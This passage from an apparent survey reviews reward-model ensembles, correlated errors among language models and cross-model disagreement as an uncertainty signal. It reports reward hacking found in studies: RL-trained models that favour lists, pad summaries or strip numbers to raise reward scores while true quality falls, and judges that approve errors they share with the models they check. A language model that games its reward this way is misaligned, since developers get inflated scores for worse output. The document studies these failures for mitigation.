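Pairs of models that split from a shared run 62.5% of the way through training kept 25–38% of the disagreement between separate runs if they continued to train all their weights, and 9–18% if they trained adapters. The adapters agreed more, but the average of two had a higher loss than one model that continued to train all its weights.

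Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried rewarding the copy for disagreeing with the original. Disagreement rose to 2.3–2.7 times its previous level, but the members' individual predictions got worse, which cancelled 93–106% of the extra gain from averaging.

These models had at most 170 million parameters, with one pair per setting, and the adapters used different optimiser settings from the full models. The exact percentages may not apply to large models, whose adapters usually branch off after pretraining. Increasing model size could reduce disagreement further, as Kirsch found with digit classifiers.

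### Reward models and why their errors matter

After pretraining, developers often train a language model to give answers that people prefer. People cannot rate every answer it produces during training, so developers train a reward model to predict their preferences. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x, y)$. The training data are pairs of answers with a label for the one that a person preferred, and the model learns scores such that

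$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred to } y_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1))}}$$

A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred.

Developers can use a reward model's scores in two main ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the program returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model's weights to raise its expected score, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

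Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both favour bad answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, as well as good answers. Suppose 1% of answers are bad but score higher than any good one. The highest-scoring of 100 random answers will be one of these 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can also make such answers more common and lead the language model to write kinds of text that the reward model never saw in training. At first both the score and the true quality rise, but eventually quality falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation.

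An ensemble could help if its members make different mistakes, since an answer that one member overrates would get normal scores from the rest.

### Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of an ensemble: their mean, their minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for variance,

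$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i(R_i)$$

Suppose five reward models score one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score a second answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 3 to 2.5, because of a single high score. The second has the higher minimum, 2.5 to 2, and the higher penalised mean with $\lambda = 0.5$, 2.5 to 1.

Coste and colleagues treated a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the ground truth, so that they could measure overoptimisation without paying people to judge every answer. They used it to label the preference data for smaller reward models, which had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members that shared a pretrained base and differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

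In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers, reward model ensembles raised the final true score by about 30% over the average single reward model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. Selecting answers by the minimum or penalised mean of the ensemble's scores showed no overoptimisation, but selecting by the plain mean did when the labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty (0.01) for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score. With noisy labels, disagreement between the reward models grew about 2.5-fold during training on the plain mean but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. Training on the mean therefore moved the language model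 towards answers on which the reward models disagreed.

This design used a larger reward model as the ground truth, so it cannot detect errors that the larger model shares with the smaller ones. For example, if the larger model also overrates long answers, the experiment counts longer answers as better.

### Different pretraining or only different fine-tuning

Gleave and Irving (2022) found that choosing examples for labelling by the disagreement of reward models worked no better than choosing at random, and suspected that the cause was the pretrained model the reward models shared. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested the effect of shared pretraining directly. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, with seeds that set both the starting weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model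 five times, giving 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising online posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries consistent with a news article.

On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest model size, for example, their mean accuracy on summaries of posts was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more on answers that one of them had selected. When two models each chose the best of 64 summaries, they agreed 43% of the time if they shared pretraining and 26% if they did not.

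The scores showed a similar pattern. Choosing the best of 64 summaries raised the selecting model's own score by 2.21 on average. The increase was 89% as large when the same summaries were scored by models with the same pretraining, and 76% as large with different pretraining. Models that share the selecting model's pretraining therefore score its chosen summaries too highly.

Combining scores from different reward models requires some care, because preference data determine only the difference between a model's scores for two answers to the same prompt. One model might score two answers 1 and 0, while another scores them 11 and 10. The minimum would then always come from the first model. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small training penalty that keeps the sum of each pair's scores near zero.

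The table compares ensembles of five reward models that differed in pretraining with ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning. Each ensemble chose the response with the highest mean score from 64 summaries or 32 assistant answers. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen response to one from the original language model.

| Task and size of each reward model | One reward model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
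|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant answers, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant answers, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

On summaries, ensembles of separately pretrained models gave roughly twice the benefit, or more, of ensembles that shared pretraining. An ensemble of five separately pretrained models with 770 million parameters each did about as well as a single model with 3 billion. The larger reward model used for evaluation had been trained on the same preference data and might share the ensembles' errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used a separate language model, PaLM 2, to judge the answers. Ensembles still did better than single models, but on assistant answers the difference between ensembles with separate and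 shared pretraining was not statistically significant.

The advantage of different pretraining was less consistent in reinforcement learning. With the weakest penalty for moving away from the original model, summaries from a model trained against a single 3-billion-parameter reward model received an average score of 1.73 from the larger reward model. The average was 2.36 with an ensemble that varied fine-tuning and 2.37 with one that varied pretraining. Varying pretraining helped much more at 770 million parameters, where the corresponding scores were 1.43, 1.56 and 2.04.

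Coste and colleagues favoured cautious ways of combining scores, but in best-of-$n$ sampling here the plain mean was usually the best method or close to it. Taking the minimum or penalising spread among the scores did slightly better only for the smallest models on summaries. These cautious methods probably help most when individual members are noisy, as they were with reversed labels.

### Errors that every reward model makes

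Eisenstein and colleagues also found five forms of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent, even when their members had different pretraining. In the assistant preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, but after reinforcement learning about half of the model's answers were. Summaries of posts became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original. Training for factual consistency made news summaries shorter and removed numbers from them, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong.

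The reward models in an ensemble can all overrate the same answers because training moves the language model far from the preference data, where the reward models extrapolate in the same direction. Suppose people slightly prefer longer summaries, and five reward models learn to add 0.9 to 1.1 points per 100 characters. If a summary gains 500 characters of padding, its scores rise by 4.5 to 5.5 points, so even the lowest score rises by at least 4.5, and the disagreement between the models is small compared with the increase.

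Later theory describes the same limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members' errors average to zero, the true reward approaches its best possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of members $n$ grows. If the members share a bias, adding members makes the language model converge to the behavior that the biased average rewards. Like Bernardino and Aparicio's analysis of classifiers, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates shared errors from individual ones and notes that disagreement reveals only the latter.

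Using several language models as evaluators has the same weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), training against several evaluators made the reward smoother than training against one, but true accuracy on school mathematics problems still rose and then fell while the evaluators' combined reward kept rising.

If shared errors are the main problem, reward models that already share pretraining may lose little by sharing more of their parameters. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three linear heads on one trunk achieved a similar true reward to three complete reward models, with one epoch of training instead of three. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than linear heads.

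### Panels of models from different developers

Language models from different developers are pretrained separately and often have different architectures, so a panel of them might avoid the errors that adapters share. But their training data overlap, and they can all choose the same misleading answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. If two models both miss 10 multiple-choice questions and choose the same wrong option on 6, their agreement is 60%. With three equally attractive wrong options, independent models would agree on about a third. Counting only joint errors prevents two accurate models from looking similar because they are both usually right. The study found that errors were more correlated between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models.

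Part of the correlation between accurate models' errors may come from the tests. If an answer key is wrong, the best models will all give the right answer and be marked as making the same mistake. Some wrong options may also be nearly correct, as the study notes, and so attract better models.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes a related measure, CAPA, that also counts agreement on correct answers and uses the models' probabilities. The paper studies similarity partly because developers use language models to judge and label other models' output. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the model it checks will approve those mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) also found systematic correlations in wrong answers and used them to group language models into families.

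*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. Correlated errors explain only part of this gap, because an equal vote also gives weak models as much influence as strong ones.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the study takes as a sign that the group has knowledge that voting fails to recover. This is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random on questions with four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

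### Disagreement over free text

When models produce free-form text, comparing their answers word for word exaggerates disagreement. For example, five answers to a question about the capital of France might be "Paris", "It's Paris", "Paris, France", "The capital is Paris" and "Lyon". If each counts as a different answer, the entropy is 1.61, the maximum for five answers. If the four that mean Paris are grouped together, the entropy falls to 0.50. This entropy over groups is called semantic entropy. Computing it requires a reliable way to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, which is harder for long answers that agree on some points and differ on others.

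The answers can come from one model sampled repeatedly or from several models. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) computes both versions, sampling one model five times with some randomness and separately taking the most likely answer from each of five adapters. Repeated sampling measures how much one model's answers vary, so it cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. If one model always answers Paris and another always answers Lyon, each has a semantic entropy of zero, and only comparing them reveals the conflict. Taking only each adapter's most likely answer hides uncertainty that all the adapters share, as in the earlier example of the coin that lands heads 51% of the time.

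*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds the entropy of one model's repeated answers to the difference in meaning between its answers and those of other models. Across a wide range of models and datasets, the sum predicted errors better than repeated sampling alone. The method is less suitable for questions with many correct answers, such as requests for a book recommendation, because different answers need not indicate uncertainty. It also underestimates uncertainty when the models have similar pretraining data.

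Grouping is unnecessary if the models all assess the same text. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), one model writes an answer and a second model computes the probability of each token in it. If the perplexity is high, the answer is likely wrong, and the system can send the question to a stronger model. The second model needs only one pass over the answer. However, unusual wording could presumably raise the perplexity of a correct answer.

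Researchers can also compare the predictions of an adapter ensemble's members for each token, given the same preceding text. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) computes the mutual information of these predictions at every position in generated code. Most positions contain brackets, indentation or keywords, on which the predictions agree, so the average over a whole program can be low even when the predictions differ at some positions. If 5 tokens out of 100 have a mutual information of 0.4 and the rest have none, the average is 0.02.
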